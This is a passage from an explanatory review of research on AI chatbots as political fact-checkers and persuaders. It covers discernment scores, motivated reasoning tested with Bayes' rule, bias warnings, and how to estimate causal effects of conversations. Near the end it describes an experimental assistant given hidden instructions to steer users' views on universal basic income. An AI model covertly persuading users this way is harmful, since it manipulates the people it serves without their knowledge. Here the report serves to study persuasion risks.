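On average, discernment fell by 4.5 points among people who had to see the answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9, so the data rule out a large benefit but don't establish harm. In the regression version, b is +3.5 points and d is −4.5, and neither is significant. General doubt would have made b negative, so the point estimates don't suggest it. ChatGPT's correct verdicts on false headlines had little effect, and its mistakes reduced discernment somewhat. The results for individual kinds of headline are less certain,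 especially the increase in belief when ChatGPT was unsure, which comes from only two headlines.

Another group read fact-checks written by people, and its discernment was 18 points higher than the control group's. Nearly all of this came from greater belief in true headlines. These fact-checks were always correct, opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, so they differed from ChatGPT's in more than authorship. The researchers also recruited this group in 2024, a year after the control group, so assignment to the two groups was not purely random.

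All the comparisons are also weaker because most participants failed an attention check partway through the study and were excluded. Among those asked about belief, the researchers excluded 63% of the control group and 55% of the group that had to see ChatGPT's answers. The people who remained may therefore differ between groups, though the difference between these two failure rates was not significant.

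### What newer models have changed

Newer chatbots are much better at recognising true headlines, at least when they can search the web. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans questioned chatbots based on GPT-5.1 about recent political headlines. Although the researchers had given them a left- or right-wing slant, the chatbots correctly labelled 80–91% of the true headlines and 85–91% of the false ones.

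Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. In the first of two studies, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points when the chatbot called them true and fell by 0.96 when it called them false. Trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 when the chatbot called them false and rose by 0.45 when it called them true. When it answered "unverifiable", trust fell by 0.63 for true headlines and 0.49 for false ones.

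A rough calculation that applies these changes in trust to two chatbots shows how much the pattern of errors matters. The older one has the GPT-3.5 error rates, with "unsure" treated as "unverifiable". The newer one is right about 85% of true headlines and 90% of false ones, and wrong about the rest.

| | Trust in false headlines | Trust in true headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chatbot | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
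| Newer chatbot | −0.7 | +0.6 | +1.3 |

A study that used only false headlines would rank the older chatbot slightly above the newer one, although the newer one improves discernment about four times as much. The older chatbot's uncertainty about true headlines makes people trust nearly everything less.

The calculation isn't a forecast. He and colleagues measured trust, which isn't quite the same as belief. They also had no untreated group, so some of the change may come from asking the same question twice. People's reactions to "unverifiable" also varied, and in the second study it slightly raised trust in true headlines. ChatGPT's uncertain answers in 2023 raised belief in false headlines, perhaps because they often began by conceding that the story was possible.

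The high accuracy may not extend to new rumours, because He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking websites and told the chatbots to cite such websites where possible. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, show how much using such sources can help. They asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". On a measure where 1 is perfect, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason at length did little better, and web search helped moderately.

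When given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best standard model scored 0.90. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so this mostly tested whether a model could find the right article and copy its conclusion. A model can't do that for a rumour nobody has checked. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are considerably more capable. Even so, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they didn't give more weight to accurate claims than to inaccurate ones when updating their answers.

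An AI's mistakes would matter less if people could recognise them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as medical diagnosis and judging headlines, including the data from the GPT-3.5 experiment. When the AI disagreed with them, people took its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Treating these shares as H and F gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. The positive c means people were reluctant to take the AI's advice, and the low d′ means they were not very good at telling when they should.

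### Scores based on distance from the truth

Some trials measure how far each answer is from the truth. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rating of 80 is 20 points from the truth if the statement is true and 80 points from it if false. If a study has equal numbers of true and false items, the average distance falls by half the amount that discernment rises. If it has more false items than true ones, general doubt also reduces the average distance.

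*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used a score of this kind with 1,265 people around the 2024 US election. In each of three rounds, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 4, read three responses to it and rated it again. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a chatbot that had the right answer and tailored its argument to the reader. Participants knew a chatbot might be present, but not which response it had written.

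Proma and colleagues analysed true and false statements separately and found that the chatbot moved people towards the truth on both, which general doubt can't explain. The overall effect could not have ruled out general doubt on its own. Ratings moved 0.35 points closer to the truth in the treatment group and 0.10 points closer in the control group, an effect of 0.25 points. Each participant saw two false statements and one true one, so lowering every rating by 0.75 points would also have brought ratings 0.25 points closer to the truth on average. The experiment tested only a chatbot that was always right.

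Participants also chose three accounts to follow, and 70% of the treatment group followed the chatbot at least once. Proma and colleagues report that the treatment group also followed people with more accurate beliefs than the control group did. To make the groups comparable, the researchers excluded the most accurate of each participant's three choices. This usually removed the chatbot for treatment participants who had followed it, but always removed the most accurate person for control participants. The control group would therefore have scored worse even if both groups had chosen people in the same way.

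*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged genuine photographs with misleading captions, and some discussed them with a fact-checking chatbot. The chatbot improved what the researchers call discernment by 0.097 standard deviations, but they scored it as distance from the truth. They mostly describe all six items as misinformation, although their scoring rules also allow for true items.

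If most of the captions were false, a chatbot that made people suspicious of every caption would have raised the score. Before the final ratings, the researchers also told participants in the treatment groups that they had seen "many true and false news" items, which could have made them more suspicious. Separate averages for true and false captions would show whether people had learnt to tell them apart.

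## Separating partisan bias from ordinary learning

Suppose a chatbot lowers belief in the Utah claim by nine points among Democrats and by three among Republicans. Partisan motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to reach the conclusion that suits one's party, could explain the difference. Voters who only want the truth would also change their beliefs by different amounts if they started with different beliefs or trusted the chatbot to different degrees. Most experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

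### The classic evidence

In an influential 2006 study, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge identified several habits in how people handle political arguments. Druckman and McGrath (2018) summarise them in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. People look for information that supports what they already believe, and they judge agreeable evidence to be stronger. They also think up counterarguments to evidence they dislike, which might leave them more convinced of their original view. A Utah voter with these habits would ask the chatbot for examples of postal fraud, find them persuasive, and argue against its account of the signature check.

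Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, defines partisan bias by how people weigh evidence. Someone who wants the truth weighs evidence by how much better it fits with a claim being true than false, while someone engaged in politically motivated reasoning gives it whatever weight keeps them in line with their group. Kahan thinks this can be rational, since one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but can affect their standing among friends.

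In one of his experiments, people read about scientists with excellent credentials, such as an MIT professor who belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Half read that the scientist thought a risk such as global warming was high, and half read that he thought it was low. People were more willing to call him an expert when he agreed with the prevailing view in their cultural group. In another experiment, people watched a film of a protest. The researchers told some that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they were gay-rights advocates. People who were told the same thing but had opposing values disagreed about basic facts, such as whether the protesters had screamed in anyone's face.

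### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

In a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, some conservatives read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. They believed the claim more than conservatives who hadn't read the correction. If this "backfire effect" were common, a fact-checking chatbot would strengthen false beliefs in the voters who most needed correcting.

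Backfire, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, doesn't seem to be common. In experiments published in 2019, covering 52 issues and more than 10,000 people, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found no correction that produced it. A review of earlier research also describes backfire as uncommon. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, cites later work by Nyhan among the evidence that people can give up partisan beliefs when they see good counterarguments.

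In a 2023 book, Alexander Coppock argued that opposing partisans tend to move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. If Republicans' average belief in a false claim starts at 60 points and Democrats' at 30, and both fall by 10, the gap between them is still 30 points. A gap that remains after a correction therefore doesn't show that one side ignored it.

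There are exceptions. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which Republicans read one of eight messages supporting government action on climate change. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. Tone may matter too. *The Fairest Test* describes a study in which AI tailored counterarguments to each participant's deeply held views. Civil counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme. But both studies measured attitudes, and people may be more willing to concede a fact than to change their position on a policy.

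### Unbiased voters who move differently

Bayes' rule shows how much a person should change their mind when they receive new evidence. Suppose two Utah voters each think there is a 60% chance that the state counts postal ballots without checking who sent them. A chatbot tells both that the claim is false. One voter thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. If the claim were true, the chatbot would have a 10% chance of wrongly calling it false. The voter should therefore now believe the claim with probability

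(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 14%

The other voter thinks the chatbot is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. For this voter, the result is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60%, so nothing changes. A researcher would see one voter fall by 46 points and the other refuse to move, although neither is biased. The table adds some other cases:

| Belief beforehand | How often the voter thinks the chatbot is right | Belief afterwards | Change |
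|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 14% | −46 points |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 78% | +18 points |
| 95% | 90% | 68% | −27 points |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | −9 points |

The voter in the third row shows a backfire effect without any bias, because a denial from a source that is wrong more often than not is evidence for the claim. Few people would think a chatbot is wrong that often in general, but some might think so about elections if they suspect the company behind it of telling it to lie. The voters in the last two rows trust the chatbot equally, but one's belief moves three times as far because they started with different levels of belief in the claim.

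What voters already know also matters. Kahan illustrates this with six invented people who all consider a new climate study modest evidence that humans are causing global warming. Two of the three Republicans had already read the study and taken it into account, so they sensibly don't count it twice. Average belief rises from 64% to 81% among the Democrats and stays at about 26% among the Republicans. The gap grows by 17 points although everyone gives the study the same weight. The same would happen in the Utah trial if one party's voters had already heard about the signature check on the news.

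### Why the classic experiments don't settle it

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this criticism to two standard designs. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, and in the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or a hostile party. Both designs randomise properly, but they change more than participants' motivation, because participants also have reasons to think an unwelcome conclusion is wrong and to distrust a hostile party.

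Kahan's experiment with the scientists has this problem. Suppose somebody thinks that half of all professors are always right about global warming and the other half might as well toss a coin. If this person is 95% sure that the risk is high and meets a professor who calls it low, the chance that he is one of the reliable ones drops from 50% to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

For somebody who is only 5% sure that the risk is high, the chance that the man is an expert rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. The two people now disagree about whether he is an expert, even though they used the same reasoning. Likewise, if Republicans call a chatbot untrustworthy after it has rejected a claim they believed, that isn't evidence of motivated reasoning, so researchers have to measure trust before the chatbot gives its verdict.

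Williams accepts that this criticism defeats the usual replies, but he still thinks partisan motivated reasoning is real. He argues that party loyalty leads people to look unconsciously for whatever helps their side's case, and that this explains the findings as a whole better than honest learning does. He may be right, but this is a judgement about many ambiguous studies, and a researcher can't use it to determine what happened in a particular trial.

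### A test in which the message should teach nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment in which an unbiased person should trust a message equally whether or not it suits their party.

1. Participants answer a question with a number. For example, the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, so what was it in 2016? They give the figure that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low.
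2. A message tells them that the true answer is higher, or lower, than their guess. It comes from either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. Participants don't know which.
3. They estimate the chance that the message came from True News, and better estimates improve their chance of a $10 bonus.

If a Republican thinks that murder rose under Obama, their guess already reflects that belief. They should therefore see "higher" and "lower" as equally likely, so neither message is evidence about its source.

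Participants nevertheless rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The main analysis covered 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other, and Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

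Thaler tested several weaknesses of the design. People may not understand what a median is, but the result was similar when their guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. They may also have answered to cheer for their party, as in expressive responding. They could have done that in their first guess, yet the half who were allowed to revise their guesses still tended to move them in their party's favour. Finally, the second screen may have made people think harder and reach a more partisan view. Thaler can't fully rule this out, but people spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds).

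Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, object that such tests are unrealistic because people don't learn from real news whether the truth is above or below their own best guess. Their alternative test relies on the fact that an unbiased person should reach the same conclusion whatever order the information comes in.

In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged six real ballot propositions, such as a Colorado plan for ranked-choice voting. Each had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show examples of Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Some participants saw these endorsements before reading a reason for or against the proposition, and others saw them afterwards. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, endorsements should matter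 more when they come first, but they didn't. Participants followed their party, and endorsements affected their support more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but somebody who trusts their party's judgement could do that without bias.

In the second experiment, the researchers left out the parties and told people to argue for or against a proposition. People assigned to argue for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. The difference was about 7% when they learnt their side after reading the information, and nearly 12% when they knew it beforehand. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how they read the information.

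This fits Williams's press secretary analogy, but it complicates chatbot trials, many of which ask participants to state a belief and then have a chatbot argue against it. Such a trial could produce motivated reasoning that wouldn't occur when a voter looks up how Utah checks ballots.

### Fact-checkers from the left and the right

He et al. used instructions and sources to give their GPT-5.1 fact-checking chatbots a political slant. One chatbot searched outlets such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, in random order, for four headlines each. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout.

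Both chatbots changed the minds of liberals and conservatives. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose negligibly more when the chatbot was on the participant's own political side. The chatbot's slant mattered somewhat more for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. Correct verdicts on these headlines raised trust less when participants saw the chatbot as politically distant too than when they saw it as moderate. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

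People also followed the chatbots' wrong verdicts in both studies. In these experiments, excessive trust in a mistaken chatbot looks like a bigger problem than resistance to a chatbot from the other political side.

The result about politically distant chatbots is weaker than it looks, because participants placed the chatbots on a political scale only after using them. Someone who disliked a verdict may have decided that the chatbot was on the other side. The slant may also have been mild, since both chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible. And voters aren't assigned their chatbots at random in everyday life. When they had a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

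### Warnings that a chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, randomised what people believed about the chatbot instead of the chatbot. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. Each participant exchanged three messages with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them truthfully of the view most economists hold. The table shows what participants read first and how far their agreement with the misconception changed on a scale from 0 to 4.

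| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement | Compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| AI may be biased, with no direction given | | No significant difference |
| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party | −0.93 | 23% less persuasion |
| The same, plus facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | −0.86 | 28% less persuasion |

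The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4% without a message to 22.1% with the strongest message.

The 28% probably understates the reduction in persuasion. Participants had to agree with the misconception at the start, so some of the fall of 1.20 is likely regression to the mean. If 0.30 of it would have happened without a conversation, the chatbot's own effect shrank from 0.90 to 0.56, or by 38%.

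People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than it fits people having stopped paying attention. But the warning also gave people a reason to think the chatbot less accurate, and a small loss of trust would be enough to explain the result. Someone who gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, and thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time, should lower their belief by 33 percentage points when the chatbot calls the claim false. If a warning cuts the 80% to 72%, the drop should be only 23 points, about 29% smaller. Arguing back is also a sensible way to test a source that may be slanted.

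Two other results fit ordinary distrust at least as well as partisan bias. The warnings had no significantly larger effect on strong partisans or on people who especially disliked the other party. They also worked whether or not the misconception suited the participant's party. People protecting their party's position should have resisted more when that position was at stake. However, the study may have been too small to detect modest differences.

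A warning can weaken persuasion without mentioning a party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some of them read a warning that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their political attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The undirected message in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study may have failed because it was gentler, describing AI systems as helpful tools whose designers try to make them balanced.

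General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100 in these experiments, which wasn't statistically significant. People evidently discounted the particular conversation without becoming much more suspicious of AI in general, so a trial that asks only about trust in AI could miss the relevant distrust. The experiments measured attitudes on issues where both sides have reasonable arguments, and the warning might work differently for factual claims. The warning was also accurate, because these chatbots were trying to persuade people. The same warning could keep voters misinformed if it came before a conversation in which a chatbot correctly explains the signature check.

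### What the Utah trial would need

Before the conversation, the researcher should ask voters to rate the claim, say whether they have heard about the signature check, and estimate how often this chatbot would be right about election rules. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction for each voter. With invented figures for a typical voter from each party:

| | Belief before | Perceived accuracy of chatbot | Predicted belief | Actual belief |
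|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 30 | 80% | 10 | 14 |
| Republican | 60 | 65% | 45 | 49 |

The Democrat falls by 16 points and the Republican by 11, but both end up 4 points above the prediction. People often change their minds less than Bayes' rule implies, so a shortfall alone isn't a sign of partisan bias. If the Republican had ended up at 57 instead, the extra 8 points would need another explanation.

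*Bayesian or biased?* used a benchmark of this kind to test the popular idea that clever people are better at fooling themselves about politics. People who did well on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark, and the study found little evidence that they were more politically biased. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) reports more mixed results, with higher cognitive ability sometimes increasing motivated reasoning and complex topics producing more of it than simple ones.

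A benchmark's accuracy depends on voters' answers, and few voters have a precise idea of how often a chatbot is right. Randomising trust would be better. The researcher could test the chatbot on election rules beforehand, show its score to a random half of voters, and then ask everyone how accurate they expect it to be. If Republicans who see a good score trust the chatbot more and then change their beliefs as much as Democrats do, distrust probably explained much of the original gap between the parties.

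To show that motivation matters, a researcher has to change people's motivation while keeping the evidence the same. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that earlier studies haven't done this cleanly. In one of the better attempts, described by Kahan, people with pro-market views read about geoengineering, a technological fix for global warming that wouldn't require limits on business. Afterwards they rated the evidence for global warming as stronger, perhaps because accepting it no longer threatened their values. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, presented the same fact to some people as real and to others as hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their views less when the fact was real, especially if it was unwelcome.

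The order test is probably the easiest to adapt for the Utah trial. Every voter would learn which party's politicians have repeated the false claim, but a random half would learn it before talking to the chatbot and the other half afterwards. Both halves would have the same information by the final rating. If Republicans believed the claim more when they learnt beforehand that their own politicians had repeated it, party loyalty would be a plausible reason. People may also remember whatever came first or last, so another group should get a neutral fact about the claim either before or after the chat.

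A trial without these measurements can still report that Republicans changed their beliefs less than Democrats, but its researchers shouldn't call the difference motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath point out that the distinction has practical consequences. Voters who doubt the chatbot's accuracy may respond to a more credible source, but voters defending their party need a reason to want the correct answer.

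## What is randomised when the treatment is a conversation

Every voter who reads a leaflet about Utah's signature check sees the same text, but chatbot conversations about the check vary because the voter writes part of each one. One voter asks how officials compare signatures and gets three paragraphs on the subject. Another types "it's all rigged anyway", and the chatbot replies about trust in government. A third asks what time the polls close. All three are in the treatment group, and the chatbot has the same instructions each time.

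Randomisation still makes the treatment and control groups comparable, so the six-point difference in the Utah trial is a sound estimate of the effect of assigning voters to the chatbot. Researchers usually want to make further claims, for instance that the chatbot's facts changed people's minds or that its polite tone helped. Each claim concerns a different estimand (the exact causal quantity a study sets out to estimate), and the trial may not have randomised the feature that the claim is about.

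### What the coin toss settles

In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) list the quantities a researcher might want to estimate. The questions in the table apply their list to Utah.

| What varies | Question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to a condition | Do voters sent to this chatbot end up believing the claim less than voters sent to chat about cooking? | Random assignment |
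| The opening message | Does it matter whether the chatbot starts with a fact or a question? | Random choice of opening message |
| The chatbot's policy | Does one chatbot work better than another? | Random choice of policy, which then stays the same throughout the trial |
| A single later message | Does mentioning the signature check in the third reply lower belief? | Random choice of that reply, or strong assumptions about the conversation before it |
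| A feature of the conversation | Do more facts lower belief? | The assumption that conversations with more facts are otherwise alike in every way that matters |
| The whole exchange | Would this voter believe something else after having that voter's conversation? | The assumption that people end up in conversations as if by lottery |

The policy is the set of rules that produces the chatbot's next message from the conversation so far. It includes the model, its settings, any search tool and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the developer gives the model before the conversation starts. Two voters under the same policy get different conversations, partly because they write different things and partly because the model generates text with some randomness. The effect of a policy is therefore an average over all the conversations it produces. An election office choosing between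 two chatbots needs to know this average, but it doesn't explain why one chatbot works better than the other.

The effect of a single message is much harder to measure. A researcher might compare voters whose chatbot mentioned the signature check in its third reply with voters whose chatbot didn't. The comparison is fair only if the earlier messages capture everything that influenced both the reply and the voter's final belief. The reply also has to mean the same thing to the voters who get it, and both kinds of reply have to occur after similar conversations. Fresh and Shin doubt that these conditions usually hold. In their example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissive replies. Long conversations are also almost always unique, so the researcher may find no similar one to compare.

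### The therapist and the troll

Fresh and Shin imagine an experiment on whether rude political conversations change attitudes to democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the rude chatbot, which opens the same way with each. The therapist calms things down, and a reader of the transcript would call the conversation fairly civil. The troll answers with an insult, and the exchange gets steadily worse.

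If researchers score each transcript for rudeness and find that people who had ruder conversations trust institutions less, they can't conclude that the rudeness lowered trust. Trolls may have trusted institutions less to begin with, and they helped make their conversations rude, so the scores partly measure who the participants are. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it determined which chatbot people got, not how they behaved towards it.

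The same trap awaits anyone who compares voters who heard many facts with voters who heard few. Suppose the treatment group in Utah consists of 500 curious voters, who ask a lot of questions, and 500 incurious ones. Suppose also that the conversation lowers belief by 9 points among the curious and 3 among the incurious, and that extra facts make no difference to either:

| | Heard many facts | Heard few facts | Fall in belief |
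|---|---|---|---|
| Curious voters | 400 | 100 | 9 points |
| Incurious voters | 100 | 400 | 3 points |
| Average fall in belief | 7.8 points | 4.2 points | |

Voters who heard many facts moved 3.6 points further, although the extra facts had no effect. The bias can also make facts appear useless or even harmful if a chatbot gives more evidence when voters argue back, because the most stubborn voters then hear the most facts.

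Adjusting for curiosity would solve the problem in this example, but only because the voters differ in no other way. In a real study, researchers would have to measure everything that affects both what people write and how much they change their minds. A finer measure of exposure, such as the number of facts heard over the whole conversation, doesn't help, because it depends on the participant just as much.

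### A study of learning through dialogue

Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot about political issues in the United States and India. Participants answered knowledge questions and rated their confidence before and after each conversation. The researchers used software to measure features of the conversations, such as the share of the chatbot's text that explained something and how often participants used words like "realize" and "understand". Participants' confidence tended to rise more when explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's text. Their knowledge tended to rise more in longer conversations, but mainly if they used more reflective language or felt more able to understand politics.

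Only the country, issue and party that a conversation covered were randomised, although the paper's subtitle, "Engagement and Efficacy Matter More Than Explanations", sounds like a causal conclusion. How much the chatbot explained, how long people stayed and how hard they thought were not randomised. Someone interested in air quality may write, reflect and learn more, whatever the chatbot does.

The chatbot's instructions make the problem worse. It was supposed to nudge people with questions whenever their answers were short or vague, and to ask after five turns whether they wanted to stop. A participant who typed one-word answers would tend to get more questions and perhaps less explanation, and could leave early, so the amount of explanation in this study partly reflects the participant's effort.

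The result for knowledge is also less encouraging than the paper's summary suggests. The total association between explanation and knowledge was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The part that ran through participants' engagement was significant but also negative, so at face value richer explanations went with less learning. Furniturewala and colleagues state in their limitations that these results are associations, not causal effects. To test the idea properly, they could randomly assign half the participants to a chatbot that explains and half to one that mostly asks questions. Even then, the experiment would reliably establish only the effect of explaining, because participants would still decide how much to engage.

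### Randomising one ingredient

Researchers usually test a feature of the conversation by writing two system prompts that differ in that feature and randomly assigning people to one of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomised the model, personalisation, the persuasion strategy and whether people had a conversation or read a fixed message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomised the model, drawn from four companies, and the prompt it received.

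*Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, shows both the strength of this method and its limits. As in the trials after the Trump and Kirk shootings, participants rated a one-sentence summary of a belief they had described themselves, here a conspiracy theory, before and after three rounds of conversation. The first experiment compared the standard chatbot, built on GPT-4, with seven variations:

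| Version | What was different | Participants | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Persuades with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | Informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | Keeps its replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expect to debate the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Announced | Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 |
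| No facts | Persuades without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| Broader statement | The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Earlier rating | Participants rate the theory before elaborating on their reasons | 137 | 10.3 |

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the standard one. After adjustment for initial belief, it lowered belief by 7.2 points less (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). The similar results for the other versions are limited evidence that they work as well as the standard one. Most of these groups had about 130 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. If a debate format had reduced the chatbot's effect by a quarter, the experiment would probably have missed it.

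This first experiment had no group that talked about something else, so its 10.9-point fall could include regression to the mean. The second experiment, with GPT-5.2, included such a group. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about pets, firefighters or medical care. So regression to the mean was small, and the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval: 58% to 101%). But nobody randomised people between the two experiments, so the larger fall in the second doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is more persuasive than GPT-4.

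Many people who started the surveys aren't in these results. The first survey went from 3,988 records to 1,290 and the second from 2,082 to 903. In the first, 1,828 were excluded for not describing a conspiracy belief, the most common reason. Others rated their theory below 50, failed an attention check or used a phone. These exclusions narrow the population to people who already believe a conspiracy theory, but they don't bias the comparison much, because nearly all of them depend on what people did before the chatbot wrote anything. Excluding people because of what happened in the conversation, for example because the chatbot never mentioned any evidence, would have undone the randomisation.

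The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of facts. The prompt for the version without facts banned counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations. Specific factual claims fell from about 12 per conversation to fewer than one, and the chatbot told far more stories. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to consider how others were affected, compared with 54% in the standard version. It cited credible sources in 2% of first messages, compared with 80% in the standard version. The experiment therefore shows that a combination of facts, reasoning and sources works better than one of stories and appeals to feeling. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the parts separately.

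They also analysed what the chatbot wrote. Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, the number of specific factual claims had practically no relationship with the change in belief. But when a language model rated how heavily the first message relied on evidence and rebuttal, each standard deviation increase in the rating was associated with a fall in belief about 5 points larger. Within the standard version, messages with more specific claims tended to get lower ratings for evidence and rebuttal (correlation −0.30).

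Both analyses compare people who influenced what the chatbot told them. When a participant's theory was false, 39.7% of the chatbot's claims were specific and checkable, compared with 35.8% when the theory was plausible. People with plausible theories also have better reasons to keep them. The randomised comparison avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight than either analysis of the transcripts.

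A researcher can also randomise within the conversation. In Utah, the software could toss a coin before the chatbot's third reply and, on heads, have the chatbot mention the signature check. The voters who are told about the check and those who aren't would be comparable up to that point, whatever they had written. The result would apply only to voters who reach the third reply, and they could still react differently to the same sentence. Fresh and Shin also discuss limiting both the voter and the chatbot to a menu of prepared messages, which makes conversations easier to compare but less natural.

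### Being offered a chatbot, using it and hearing the claim

A voter who has access to a chatbot may never open it, or may use it every day without asking about postal ballots. A trial can estimate the effect of being offered the chatbot, of using it, or of hearing about a particular claim from it, and these effects can differ greatly in size.

In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, which had 3,160 participants, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue about universal basic income, but it could do so only when the subject came up naturally. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and that group had more than 92,000 in total. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which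 raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching the same share without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

The trial's effect of 0.034 standard deviations is an average that includes the 40% who never heard about basic income, and it would presumably have been even smaller without the changes to the platform. It is the right estimate of what a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, but it understates how persuasive the messages were.

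Comparing the 60% with the other 40% wouldn't give a better answer. People who talk to an assistant about jobs and the economy probably differ from people who use it for recipes, and their views on basic income might have changed differently anyway.

### Encouraging use instead of requiring it

Researchers can estimate the effect of use without forcing anybody to use anything. In an encouragement design, they randomly choose some voters and encourage them to use the chatbot, for example with a link and a reminder. Everyone remains free to use it or not. Then

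effect among those induced to use it = effect of assignment ÷ difference in use

The effect of assignment is the average difference between the groups as randomised, whatever people then did. Suppose 40% of Utah voters encouraged to ask a chatbot about postal voting do so, compared with 10% of the others, and belief in the false claim is 1.2 points lower in the encouraged group. Among people who used the chatbot only because they were encouraged to, the effect is a reduction of 1.2 ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 4 points.

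The division works because only some voters change what they do:

| Voters | Share | Contribution to the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot with or without encouragement | 10% | None |
| Use it only if encouraged | 30% | 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points |
| Don't use it either way | 60% | None |

The 4 points apply only to the 30% in the middle row. The trial doesn't measure the effect on the 10% who would have asked anyway, though they are the people chatbots already influence.

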